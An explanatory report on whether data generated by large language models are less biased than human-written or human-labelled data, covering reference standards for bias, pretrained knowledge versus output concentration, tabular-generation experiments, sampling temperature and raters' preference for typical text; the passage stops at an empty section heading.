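# Is data generated by large language models less biased than data people write, label or check?

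## What is being compared, and what counts as bias

A large language model is a program that learns from text to predict the text that comes next. Nearly all the training material used to come from people, who wrote the web pages and books or were hired to label examples. Developers now also use language models to produce text, labels and records for training and testing other models. Researchers usually call this output synthetic data. A plainer name is generated data, and the model that produces it is the generator.

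*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) tests whether generated examples strengthen one known flaw in a small model. Its limitations section raises the broader question of whether generated data are less biased than human data. Zhang and Pavlick point out that data people wrote or audited also carry implicit biases. A generator's broad knowledge of the world may correct some biases, in certain cases better than people would. But generated data are also less varied than human data, and their concentration on typical cases may reinforce bias. Zhang and Pavlick ask future researchers to "disentangle these two effects" and find out how much each one matters.

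In this report, the knowledge effect is the change in bias that comes from what the generator learned beforehand, and concentration is the tendency to repeat typical cases and under-produce rare ones. Both can occur in a single dataset. A generator asked for a thousand stories about surgeons might leave out the insults and factual errors that a few tired annotators would have included, and might also name nine hundred of the surgeons David.

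Generated data may also be less biased because developers can tailor it, for instance by requesting a balanced representation of different classes. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024) count this as a benefit in *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data*. It is easy to mistake for the knowledge effect, but the balance comes from the person who requests it and depends little on what the generator learned. Liu, Wei and colleagues also warn that generated data can amplify biases or add new ones unless someone designs and tests it carefully.

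### How a model produces data

Developers use generated data in both main parts of training, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across trillions of tokens of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. In post-training, developers tune the model on instructions, on preferences between answers and on rewards for success before they release it.

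To produce texts, a developer starts with a prompt, an instruction such as "write a two-star review of a kettle", and may add a few human-written examples for the generator to imitate. The generator then samples a text by computing a probability for every possible next token, drawing one at random according to those probabilities, appending it and repeating. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favour the most likely tokens. Because the draws are random, one prompt can yield many different texts, though they may closely resemble each other. Finally, the developer filters the output, using rules, another model or human readers to discard part of it.

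*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents these steps in unusual detail for a family of six open models. Repeatedly asking a model for a programming exercise tends to produce similar exercises, so the team built each prompt from one of 1,304 reference programs, a snippet of 20 to 30 lines of real Python code, and a random set of attributes such as difficulty and field of application. The programs and attributes alone allow about 66 billion combinations. After the team removed exercises that broke off or ran too long, 259 million remained. The team left most of its generated pretraining data unverified. It did not compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the code, reasoning that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of valid tokens. Despite the varied prompts, 73% of the exercises ended with "Good luck!", which the team then removed. A tendency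 to make the engineer in an exercise a man would be harder to notice than a repeated phrase, and a filter for broken or overlong text would not remove it.

The question has become pressing because developers now use trillions of generated tokens to train models. The K2 Team made roughly 10 trillion tokens of generated pretraining data, and trained four of its models on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. For another open model, the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion generated tokens, about 6.5 trillion of which came from rephrasing human web documents, for example into questions and answers. The models in *It's All Training* (2026) learned from an entirely generated corpus. At this scale, a new model can pick up the generator's biases along with its basic knowledge, well before post-training begins.

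Text collected as human writing can also contain AI writing. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, ran a detection program on a random sample of 10,000 English-language web pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10%. A recent crawl of the web is therefore a poor substitute for human writing, and a careful comparison needs older text or text with a recorded origin.

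Audited data are data that people or filters have reviewed and then corrected or pruned, whether a person or a model produced them. Auditing practices vary widely. *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data* (Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 research papers on generating synthetic text and found no consistent metrics, concepts or approaches for evaluating it. "Human data" may also mean raw web text, the work of paid annotators or a corpus that several rounds of reviewers have cleaned, and a generator may appear less biased when compared with one of these than with another.

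### What the model supplies

Developers use generators in three ways, and bias gets in differently each time.

Sometimes the model writes the text itself, as with the programming exercises. Any part of the text can then be biased, including who appears in it, what they do, how they speak and which phrases recur.

A model can also label text that people wrote. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as annotators that score web documents for qualities such as educational value. Developers then use the scores to filter huge collections. Labelling doesn't change the text of the documents, so if they rarely mention deaf people, it won add any mentions. But the scores can affect which documents developers keep, which may make such mentions more or less rare in the filtered collection.

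In the remaining use, the model fills in records about people, such as survey answers, clinical notes or rows of a table. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models produce more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers. The prompt gave an occupation, and the model filled in name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. Here the make-up of the population is part of the output. A single record of a white male carpenter is unobjectionable, and any bias would show only across thousands of records.

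### Four kinds of bias

An *artifact* is a surface pattern that predicts the label in a dataset without being a reason for it. In language inference, a standard test task, a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another. Pairs in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first tend to be labeled "follows", so a model can score well by counting shared words. Such a model will wrongly label "the judge thanked the lawyer" as following from "the lawyer thanked the judge". Zhang and Pavlick tested this kind of bias, which need not involve any group of people.

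A dataset may contain *stereotyped associations*, which link a group with a trait, a role or a tone. For example, it may have equal numbers of male and female engineers but describe the men mostly as "brilliant" and the women mostly as "supportive", a bias that counting the men and women would not reveal.

A *representation gap* is the difference between a group's share in a dataset and its share in a stated reference population. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) gives an example from BOLD, a collection of prompts for testing language models. Among the prompts in its race category, 1.3% concern Hispanic people, who make up 18.7% of the US reference population, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. The prompts come from Wikipedia, so the gap existed before any language model generated text from them.

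A label can depend on who assigned it. One annotator may read "you people are unbelievable" as abuse and another as banter. If annotators from one age group or region do most of the labeling, the dataset records their reading as the correct one. Replacing them with a model does not remove this dependence, because someone still has to decide whose reading the model should reproduce. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) instructed models to take on a demographic persona before rating a text, which makes the choice of annotator an explicit part of the prompt.

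Social bias is a systematic difference in how a dataset portrays, labels or serves groups of people. Stereotyped associations and representation gaps are forms of social bias, and labels that depend on the annotator often are too. These categories can overlap. If "she" appears in nearly every biography labeled "nurse", the pronoun is both an artifact and a stereotyped association.

### One dataset, several verdicts

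An invented example shows how data can have one kind of bias without another. A firm wants a model to classify references for engineers as "recommend" or "do not recommend". It has 1,000 references that its managers wrote, half of them recommendations. It then has a generator write another 1,000, also half of them recommendations, and prompts it for equal numbers of men and women. In the firm's country, 25% of engineers are women.

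| Measure | Managers' references | Generated references |
|---|---|---|
| Share that concern women | 20% | 50% |
| Distance from the population (25%) | 5 points | 25 points |
| Distance from equal shares (50%) | 30 points | 0 points |
| How often women are "warm", minus how often men are | 30% − 10% = 20 points | 15% − 10% = 5 points |
| Labels that the word "outstanding" alone predicts correctly | 60% | 85% |

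The last row needs explaining. In the managers' set, "outstanding" occurs in 200 of the 500 recommendations and 100 of the other 500 references. Answering "recommend" when the word appears and "do not recommend" when it doesn't is therefore right for 200 + 400 = 600 of the thousand. In the generated set, the word occurs in 400 of the recommendations and 50 of the other references, so the same rule is right for 400 + 450 = 850. Guessing would be right for about 500.

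The generated references are less biased in how they describe women, but more biased in that one stock word reveals the answer. A model trained on them might treat men and women more alike but fail on a reference that praises someone in plain language. Whether the generated references are more or less biased in the share of women depends on which of two rows in the table is used. Combining the rows into a single bias score would require weights, which the data don't include, so the firm would have to decide whether it cares more about missed candidates or about the adjective "warm".

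The table also doesn't show what caused each result. The lower figure for "warm" might be a knowledge effect, and the stock word might be a result of concentration, but the even split between men and women came from the prompt.

### The choice of reference standard

Two rows of that table measure the same references against different targets, and neither target is a mistake. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, the Carnegie Mellon University philosophers Danks and London (2017) define bias as deviation from a standard, and add that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. For example, they cite figures in which women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the general population's share of women, but deciding whether either deviation is unjust requires a moral standard and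 more facts than these percentages.

The target that a dataset should meet is its reference standard. It can be a population, a human dataset or a norm such as equal treatment. If 25% of the engineers in a population are women, a dataset with 50% is biased against the population and unbiased against parity, and a dataset with 25% is the reverse. No dataset can satisfy both. With a share of *p* per cent women,

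|*p* − 25| + |*p* − 50| ≥ 25,

so whatever a developer gains on one standard beyond a certain point comes straight out of the other.

The choice of target can change which of two real systems counts as less biased. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, scored the same models against British workforce statistics and against equal shares of men and women. For each occupation they took 100 outputs, without telling the model what mix of genders to aim for, and measured how far the share of men and women lay from the target. Against the workforce statistics, Qwen2.5-7B was off by 13.2 points on average and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B by 17.6. Against equal shares, the errors were 30.8 and 25.2 points. The larger model is thus less biased by the workforce standard but more biased by parity. The differences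 are modest, but a reader who saw only one of the comparisons would think the ranking more settled than it is.

Which standard fits depends on the use. Jiang and colleagues mention medical diagnosis as a case for true frequencies and educational texts as a case for equal ones. Danks and London imagine a healthcare allocation system that helps to shape the future population. Its developers might train it on deliberately unrepresentative data to avoid preserving an unjust status quo. Studies of jobs and gender have used both true and equal frequencies. van der Linden and colleagues compare their generated workers with US labour statistics, but treat the statistics as a description rather than an ideal, since faithful copying can make existing inequities look natural. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), a study of the occupations that models recommend to people, uses a perfectly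 even distribution as its reference, so a model that matched the labour statistics exactly would still count as biased.

A human dataset can also serve as the standard. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) describes a common worry as whether generated data reflect the underlying human distribution or show distributional biases instead. On that reading, every departure from the human data is a bias, even one that removes a stereotype, so generated data could at best equal human data. To find that generated data are less biased, one has to measure both against another standard.

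Much of the literature doesn't state the standard against which it judges bias. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey, found that papers on the same language task often understand bias differently, and that even papers with clear motives often fail to explain which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) found that only 34 of 189 papers explicitly defined bias without relying on mathematics. Of the other 155, 61 gave examples instead of a definition and 94 relied on a metric alone. A metric can be checked, but it has a standard built into it, whether or not anyone defends that choice. The definition that *Divided by discipline?* (2024) adopts from earlier work requires someone to specify the standard, because it defines bias as the mismatch between the ideal and the actual distribution of labels and user attributes.

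"Generated data are less biased than human data" has no definite meaning until one specifies which data are being compared, what is measured and what standard counts as unbiased. Without these, two people can agree on every number and still disagree about the claim. One can check, for example, whether the use of "warm" differs less between men and women in the generated references than in the managers' references, with equal use as the standard.

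## How a pretrained model's knowledge could correct bias

Human datasets tend to come from narrow sources. A few dozen crowd workers on one platform might write all the sentences, or one hospital might supply all the patient records, so the data reflects those workers' habits or that hospital's mix of patients. If the hospital treated only three patients under 40 during an epidemic and all three died, a classifier trained on its records may associate youth with a higher risk of death.

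A pretrained model has learned from far more sources, including medical papers, census reports, news stories and forum posts from thousands of places. To predict such text well, it had to learn a lot about how age relates to illness. If a developer shows it the hospital's records and asks for more, it may therefore write more records of young patients, most of whom survive. These would fill in a group nearly missing from the sample and weaken an accidental correlation. Similarly, when a model generates text, one annotator's favorite phrase could have little influence compared with everything else the model has learned about how people write.

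The weak step in this argument is inferring that data is accurate because it is broad. A million forum posts can repeat the same mistake, in which case the hospital's small sample is more reliable.

### Three routes to lower bias

Generated data can also be less biased for reasons that have little to do with the model's knowledge of the world. During post-training, developers reward the answers that raters prefer. If the raters dislike stories in which every nurse is a woman, the tuned model will learn that such stories are unacceptable and write fewer of them, which doesn't require learning how many nurses are women. The user may also ask for balanced data, and the model may comply.

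The three routes can lead to different numbers. If women make up 40% of a country's heart-attack patients but only 20% of one hospital's records, world knowledge would push women's share of the generated records towards 40%. Post-training might push it to 50% or higher, depending on what the raters rewarded. With a request for equal numbers, the target is 50%. A short program could achieve that by choosing each patient's sex by coin toss before the model fills in the rest.

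The distinction matters most for biases that nobody has noticed. Raters and users can discourage a bias only if they have at least a rough idea of it. For example, a hospital that doesn't know its blood-pressure monitor is faulty can't ask for corrected readings, but a model that has learned what normal readings look like might correct them anyway.

### When the prior helps

A model's prior is what it expects before it sees any of the user's records. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, describe a generator's output as roughly a mixture of this prior and the examples in the prompt. In simplified form, for the share of some group:

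generated share = (1 − *a*) × prior share + *a* × sample share,

where *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the sample. Suppose that 30% of a region's patients are over 65 but only 10% of one clinic's, and that the model's prior is 26%. With *a* = 0.5, the generated share is 18%. That is still too low, but the error has shrunk from 20 points to 12. If the prior were 4%, the generated share would be 7%, and the generated records would be worse than the clinic's own.

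So the argument works when the prior is closer to the reference standard than the human sample is. The mixture's error is the weighted average of the two errors, so giving such a prior any weight reduces the error. A prior that is further from the truth than the sample can also help if the two errors lie on opposite sides of the truth and partly cancel. For example, a prior of 60% is further from the truth than the clinic's 10%, but an equal mixture gives 35%, which is closer. People can rely on this only if they know the true share, in which case they could set it directly.

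*Foundation Priors* (Misra, 2025) proposes a second weighting, which the analyst controls. It treats generated records as draws from a subjective prior, not as observations, and uses a "trust parameter" to set how much they count in an analysis. An analyst who doubts the generator can lower this parameter. The analyst can't directly set the weight *a* inside the generator, although the number of examples in the prompt affects it.

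*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tests how good language models' priors are. The researchers asked models for 178 statistics about health, salaries and company funding, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in the blood. They randomly combined the conditions that define each group, so the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each model gave its estimate as a probability distribution. The researchers then compared the centre of that distribution with an estimate from a few real records drawn at random from the same population.

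The priors were about as accurate as estimates from five real records. OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than a five-record sample for 74% of the health statistics, but more accurate than a thirty-record sample for only 38%. For salaries, the figures were 37% and 9%. The prior was more useful when combined with real records than when used alone. For company funding, combined estimates were better than estimates from the same records alone in 70% to 82% of cases. For health, they were better in 70% of cases with five records but had no advantage with thirty.

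Renda and colleagues' figure of five records comes from comparing the models with random samples, whose errors shrink as the samples grow. A hospital that mostly treats one ethnic group can collect ten thousand records without reducing the skew in its data. A prior worth five random patients could still describe the population better than that dataset does. Renda and colleagues did not test skewed samples. Their models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

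### Filling gaps in a small table

Tables of records are a good test of the argument because anyone can count how many people from each group they include. A developer puts a few dozen real records in a prompt as text, along with a description of the columns, and asks the model to generate more.

*Curated LLM* (Seedat, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that world knowledge can help. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 just 20 records of Covid patients from Brazil. A sample that small can miss whole groups, such as everyone aged 40 or below. TVAE, a conventional generator that learns only from the table, produced only the kinds of patients in the sample. GPT-4 also produced patients of the missing kinds, and they overlapped with real patients whom the researchers had held back.

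Those extra patients were useful for training. Seedat and colleagues trained one classifier on the 20 real records and others on generated ones, then tested them all on real patients. On average, the groups with no records in the sample gained most from GPT-4's data. Accuracy rose by 8.7 percentage points for patients in the census category *amarela* (people of East Asian descent), who had at most one record in any sample, and by 6.4 points for a younger age group, which had at most six. With TVAE's data, accuracy for the same two groups fell by 2.0 and 3.4 points. These groups are among the five that benefited most, so their gains are not typical.

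Another comparison suggests that the gain came from the model's knowledge. When Seedat and colleagues removed the background and the column descriptions from the prompt, leaving only the numbers, a score for how realistic the records were fell from 0.41 to 0.13, below TVAE's 0.33. A column has to be labelled as patients' ages for the model to use what it has learned about ages.

But the 20 records were a random sample from the dataset that Seedat and colleagues used to test the classifiers. Groups were missing by chance, and the sample contained no misleading evidence about them. Correcting a consistently skewed sample is harder.

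A model may also have learned more about a population than its generated records reflect. *A Note on Statistically Accurate Tabular Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) compares ways of generating records of Californians of different ages and ethnic groups. In one, the model wrote the rows directly. In another, it gave the probability of each ethnic group at each age, and an ordinary program drew the rows from those probabilities. The drawn rows were closer to the real population. The knowledge argument therefore depends on the prior that governs the model's output, which can be less accurate than the probabilities the same model gives when prompted for them.

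### What happens when the examples are skewed

Recasens and colleagues directly tested the effect of skewed examples on four open models: Granite-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-70B. They used the columns of Adult, a set of American census records that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. First they had each model write records without examples, to see its prior. They then built prompts of 20 to 80 examples that resembled the model's own output, except that they chose the share of one group, such as Black people. They generated 5,000 new records at each setting.

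The models mostly copied the skew. In all four, the share of Black people in the output rose roughly linearly with their share in the examples. As the number of examples grew, the output moved closer to the prompt and further from the prior, which means that *a* in the formula above increased.

The generated data also reproduced links between columns in the examples. In another experiment, Recasens and colleagues kept high earners at 50% of the men in the examples and varied their share among the women. The share of high earners among generated women changed accordingly, while the share among generated men stayed near 50% in most models. Granite-8B also reproduced an arbitrary pattern in which Black women and white men earned more than white women and Black men, even though the averages for each sex and each race showed little of this pattern.

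Qwen-70B, the largest model, responded most strongly to the women's incomes in the examples. If world knowledge were the main influence, one would expect the skew to affect it least, since it has presumably learned the most about the world. But larger models are also better at picking up a pattern from a prompt.

We shouldn't read too much into this result, because the prompts instructed the models to mirror the distributions in the examples, including any skew. The prompts also didn't specify which population the records should represent. The records alone don't show whether a hospital sampled its patients badly or serves a mostly Black neighbourhood, in which case copying the skew is correct.

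*Mitigating and Assessing Bias and Fairness in Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Tabular Data* (Subah, 2024), a Cambridge master's thesis, suggests that the instruction is only part of the explanation. Subah used COMPAS, a set of American criminal records that researchers use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. She gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 40 records without any instructions or description. The output was realistic but close to a set of copies, with almost none of the real data's variety.

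She also varied which records the model received. Some sets were random, some had equal numbers by race and outcome, and some reversed the dataset's usual pattern, in which Black defendants are labeled "reoffended" more often than white defendants. The table shows the resulting gap between the two groups in how often they have that label. The gap in the real data is 13 points.

| Records in the prompt | Gap without a description | Gap with description and instructions |
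|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 points | 13 points |
| Balanced | 17 points | 13 points |
| Reversed pattern | 52 points | 32 points |

In the last row, the gap runs the other way, against white defendants. Describing the task shrank this gap by 20 points but did not come close to removing it. The reduction is consistent with the description letting the model use its knowledge of the justice system. The other differences in the table are too small to interpret, because the results varied a lot between Subah's five runs.

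With random records and a full description, the gap was 7 points for 20 examples, 13 for 40 and 16 for 500. This fits the idea that the prior has more influence when the sample is small, though the margins of error are wide here too. The 7-point gap is further from the real data but closer to equal treatment, so whether it is an improvement depends on which of the two is the standard.

### Knowledge or an imposed constraint

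Some of the largest reductions in bias come from studies that ask the model for fairness, so it is hard to attribute them to the model's knowledge. Subah added various fairness instructions to her prompt. With equally balanced records and no such instruction, the gap was 13 points. A general request for data that were unbiased with respect to race cut it to 3, and an instruction to make the outcome independent of race cut it to 4. But when she asked for both races to have an equal probability of the label, which is what the gap measures, it was 14. Asking for fairness can therefore reduce bias, but a more precise request doesn't always reduce it more. The generated records also became somewhat less varied.

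In *FairTabGen*, Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a single prompt containing 200 patient records from MIMIC-IV, a large American hospital dataset, and an instruction to use its knowledge of "healthcare and causal fairness". Black patients made up 18% of the real records and 49% of the generated ones.

World knowledge probably doesn't explain that jump, because far fewer than half of Americans are Black. The prompt told the model to mirror the distributions in the examples, not to produce equal numbers. The mention of fairness, together with race as the sensitive attribute, may have led GPT-4o to produce equal groups. The generated data match equal shares almost perfectly but are off by 31 points from the hospital's own population. Nagesh and colleagues list the skewed racial distribution among their limitations.

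They then trained classifiers to predict which patients would stay in hospital for more than four days, and tested them on real patients. AUROC, the usual measure of accuracy here, is the chance that a classifier ranks a random long-stay patient above a random short-stay one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other columns show how much the predictions changed on average when the researchers switched a patient's recorded race, and how much the rate of predicted long stays differed between Black and white patients.

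| Source of training data | AUROC | Change after switching race | Gap between races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.851 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| DECAF, a fairness method without a language model | 0.816 | 0.097 | 0.012 |
| Seedat and colleagues' method | 0.639 | 0.081 | 0.024 |
| FairTabGen | 0.644 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

The last two rows come closest to separating the effect of the model's knowledge from that of the fairness instruction. Nagesh and colleagues borrowed the structure of their prompt from Seedat and colleagues, whose method uses the model's knowledge but includes no fairness instruction. With that method, switching the patient's race changed the predictions about twice as much as with real records. Only FairTabGen improved on this measure, so the improvement is probably due mostly to the fairness instruction.

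The gap between races shrank from 0.065 to 0.024 without the instruction, but the classifier also became much less accurate, and a classifier that guesses at random has no gap. DECAF reduced the gap to 0.012 with no pretrained knowledge of medicine and lost far less accuracy. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a generator had useful knowledge about patients.

*Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the source of the gain clearer. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on whole tables, so it learned from far more than a few examples in a prompt. Without further treatment, its records were not reliably less biased than the real ones. In the Adult data, a score for how much a classifier's income predictions revealed about gender was 7.01 with generated records and 2.52 with real ones.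 But the gap between men and women in predicted high incomes was slightly smaller, at 17 points with generated records and 20 with real ones. On a dataset of school students, both measures were a little lower with the generated records.

Li and colleagues then looked for a new generator that minimises

*I*(protected; advantaged) + *β* × *D*(old, new).

Here *I* is the mutual information between protected columns, such as gender, and advantaged ones, such as income. It is zero when knowing a person's gender doesn't help predict their income. *D* measures how far the new generator departs from the old one, and *β* sets how much weight *D* gets.

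One of their methods does this by blending two probabilities when the model fills in the income. Suppose the old generator gives a high income to 30% of men and 10% of women, or 20% overall. Averaging each group's rate with the overall rate gives 25% for men and 15% for women, and using only the overall rate gives 20% for both. In the Adult data, this method cut the mutual-information score from 7.01 to 0.02 and the gap in predicted high incomes from 17 points to 6. Accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.1%.

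That is a good result for a debiasing method, but it isn't evidence for the knowledge argument, because the blending formula contains no information about how much men and women earn. The formula would remove a true difference as well as a false one, and someone had to decide beforehand that income should not depend on gender.

### Stereotypes in the prior

One objection is that the model's prior also contains stereotypes, because the web does. If so, a generator could add bias to a sample that had little. In their COMPAS experiments, Recasens and colleagues gave the models 80 real records drawn at random, with no skew introduced. The racial gap in the generated data was between 13 and 19 points for three of the models, close to the 13 points in Subah's real data, but it was 51 points for Qwen-70B. Since the sample was right on average, Qwen-70B added a large bias instead of correcting one.

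Generators can also under-represent groups when they don't start from a human sample. *Privasis* (2026) describes a large dataset of private documents about invented people, generated from scratch. East Asian, Latin American, Hispanic and Mestizo people are particularly under-represented in its profiles compared with real-world demographics. The pipeline had several stages, so the model's prior may not be the only cause, but broad pretraining evidently did not prevent the gap.

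*The Personality Trap* (2026) shows the prior more directly. Five language models received only people's scores on a personality questionnaire and had to invent the rest, including demographic details. Any pattern in those details that the scores can't explain must come from the models or the wording of the prompt. The invented people largely matched the personalities in the scores, but a model could match those and still get ages or ethnicities wrong.

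Defenders of generated data can reply that post-training has changed the model's prior. A released model no longer repeats the web's associations at their original strength, and the over-representation of women in generated stories suggests that it sometimes leans the other way. This somewhat weakens the claim that generators must reproduce old stereotypes. But it also gives up part of the original argument, because any improvement from post-training comes from the people who chose what to reward. Post-training may also overshoot the population's actual proportions instead of bringing the output closer to them.

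None of these experiments on tables shows how much post-training contributes. Recasens and colleagues attribute what a model generates when given no examples to pretraining, but if developers tuned the model before release, that output would reflect the tuning too. Separating the two effects would require giving the same records to a model before and after post-training and comparing what it writes.

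## How generated data become concentrated, and when that produces bias

A model may estimate correctly that 10% of a country's nurses are men and still write a thousand stories about nurses in which only a dozen of the nurses are men. The sampling settings, the prompt and post-training can all push its output towards typical cases. Researchers often call the result mode collapse, after the mode, the most common value in a distribution. Model collapse is a separate effect that occurs when models train repeatedly on model output.

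### Sampling that favours likely words

Before a generator draws a token, the temperature *T* changes the probabilities as follows:

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the model's original probability for option *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the probability after the adjustment. At *T* = 1 the probabilities don't change. Below 1, likely options gain probability and unlikely ones lose it, which is called sharpening. At *T* = 0.5, for example, the formula squares every probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A 60/40 split becomes 69/31 (0.36 and 0.16, rescaled), and a 90/10 split becomes about 99/1. Rarer options lose a larger proportion of their probability. The option that had 40% keeps about three quarters of it, while the one that had 10% keeps about an eighth.

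These figures illustrate sharpening but don't predict what a real model will do, because models sharpen word by word and many different words can refer to the same group of people. Suppose a model makes the surgeon in a story a woman 60% of the time, named Maria, Anna or Chloe with equal probability, and a man named David 40% of the time. At *T* = 0.5, each woman's name has a 14% chance and David has a 57% chance, so most of the surgeons are now men instead of women.

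Another common setting, top-p sampling, removes unlikely tokens altogether. With *p* = 0.9, the program keeps just enough of the most likely tokens for their probabilities to add up to at least 90%, and draws only from those. A name with a 2% chance might then never appear in that position, however many stories the developer requests.

Sampling can't be the whole explanation, though. Some of the strongest concentration described below occurred at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off.

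### One short prompt, many times

*Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 chooses Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked to pick a random weekday, and that four cities make up 75% of Gemma-3's answers when it names a city.

A person asked to name a weekday 500 times would probably start to vary the answer. A model usually handles each request separately, with no record of its earlier answers, so a model that answers "Wednesday" 80% of the time would produce about 400 Wednesdays in 500 requests. Requesting more answers makes the dataset larger without changing the proportions, but a single request for a list of all the weekdays would produce each one once.

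Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, studied how this affects training data. They used ChatGPT to write texts for training topic classifiers, such as New York Times articles about tennis or the federal budget. Their simple prompt gave only the topic and the newspaper. Their varied prompts added a subtopic, a length, a writing style and a continent, which a program chose at random for each request. The newspaper articles had 600 possible combinations per topic.

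With the simple prompt, 68% of the articles ChatGPT generated were set in North America and 0.7% in Africa, according to a classifier that the researchers trained to recognise locations. The researchers also labelled 100 of the human articles by hand and found that most were about North America, so the imbalance was not all due to ChatGPT. But the generated articles did not always follow the human pattern. The real tennis articles were set in North America much more often than in Oceania, while the generated ones showed the opposite, perhaps because of the Australian Open.

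The varied prompts gave the continents roughly equal numbers of articles, which removes bias only if equal shares are the standard. Oceania got about as many articles as Asia, even though Asia has around a hundred times as many people.

Yu and colleagues then trained classifiers on each set and tested them on real texts. Across four datasets (news, product reviews, Reddit posts and technical questions), the varied prompts raised accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points. They also matched the simple prompt's results at 5% of the cost of querying ChatGPT. A likely reason is that the varied subtopics and styles gave the classifier more ways to recognise a topic. When the researchers fixed one attribute and varied the rest, accuracy usually fell. Spreading the generated news articles evenly across continents can't have helped by making them more like the test data, because the real articles were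 mostly about North America.

Yu and colleagues used a model that is long out of date, so their percentages are weak evidence about current generators. But later work also finds that generated examples tend to be typical. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, from September 2026, compares how easily a classifier learns human and generated examples by recording how often it gets each example right during training. For sentiment and emotion classification, most of the generated datasets were easier to learn than the human ones. One generator, Gemma 27B, produced none of the hard examples that the human emotion data contained.

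The same researchers tried four prompts, from a bare instruction to one that asked for ambiguous cases, and found no consistent effect on how easy the examples were. That seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' result, but Yu and colleagues changed the content of the prompt each time, whereas the more detailed prompts here contained the same human examples in every request. The added detail therefore didn't make the requests more varied. The output was so repetitive that the researchers often had to generate 3 to 25 times more data to match the size of the human dataset after removing near-duplicates. They used open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and larger ones might repeat themselves less.

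Changing the prompt every time varies only the things that someone thought to list. The K2 Team generated programming exercises from billions of possible prompts, but most of the exercises ended with the same two words.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the concentration to the people who rate model outputs. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. If raters also like familiar text, post-training on their ratings will teach the model to write it.

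To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The researchers then checked how probable each answer was according to a base model, one that has had pretraining but no post-training. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and they describe a rater's reward as

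reward = true quality + *α* × log(base probability),

where *α* is the strength of the taste for typical text.

Developers tune the model to earn high rewards but usually add a penalty, with strength *β*, for moving too far from the base model. Among answers of equal quality, the best trade-off is

tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^*γ*, with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*.

This is the same sharpening formula, with *T* = 1/*γ*. If *α* and *β* are equal, *γ* is 2, and the tuned model turns a 60/40 split into 69/31 even when the developer samples at a temperature of 1. If raters don't prefer typical text, *α* is 0 and the split stays at 60/40.

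In the HelpSteer data, *α* was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model, with a margin of 0.07. These values are clear evidence of a preference and show which way raters push the model. We can't put them straight into the formula to work out how far, because they come from the average probability per token and the formula applies to whole answers.

Zhang and colleagues also compared versions of Tulu-70B from before and after each stage of post-training, which the studies of tables in the previous section did not do. They asked each version to continue poems and scored how much the results differed in meaning, from 0% (identical) to 100% (unrelated). The base model scored 45%. The score fell to 21% after the model was trained to imitate example answers, and to 11% after training on preferences. Each stage therefore removed about half of the remaining diversity. Typicality bias could explain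 the second drop, but the first came before any training on preferences.

Researchers disagree about how much each stage of training affects diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which learning from examples preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that training on examples can increase or reduce diversity, and that some models' output is more varied than the data it should match. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) finds that the training data led models to write so many stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias.

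If Zhang and colleagues are right, some of the concentration in generated data comes from human judgments, so switching to human-annotated data wouldn't necessarily avoid it. A firm that pays people to pick the best human-written stories may also end up with the most familiar ones. Collecting more ratings wouldn't fix this, because it would only measure the same taste more precisely.

Raters can prefer typical text without preferring stereotypes. The HelpSteer test didn't examine stereotypes, and if raters dislike them, post-training could make a model's stories both more alike and less stereotyped.

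### Asking for several answers at once

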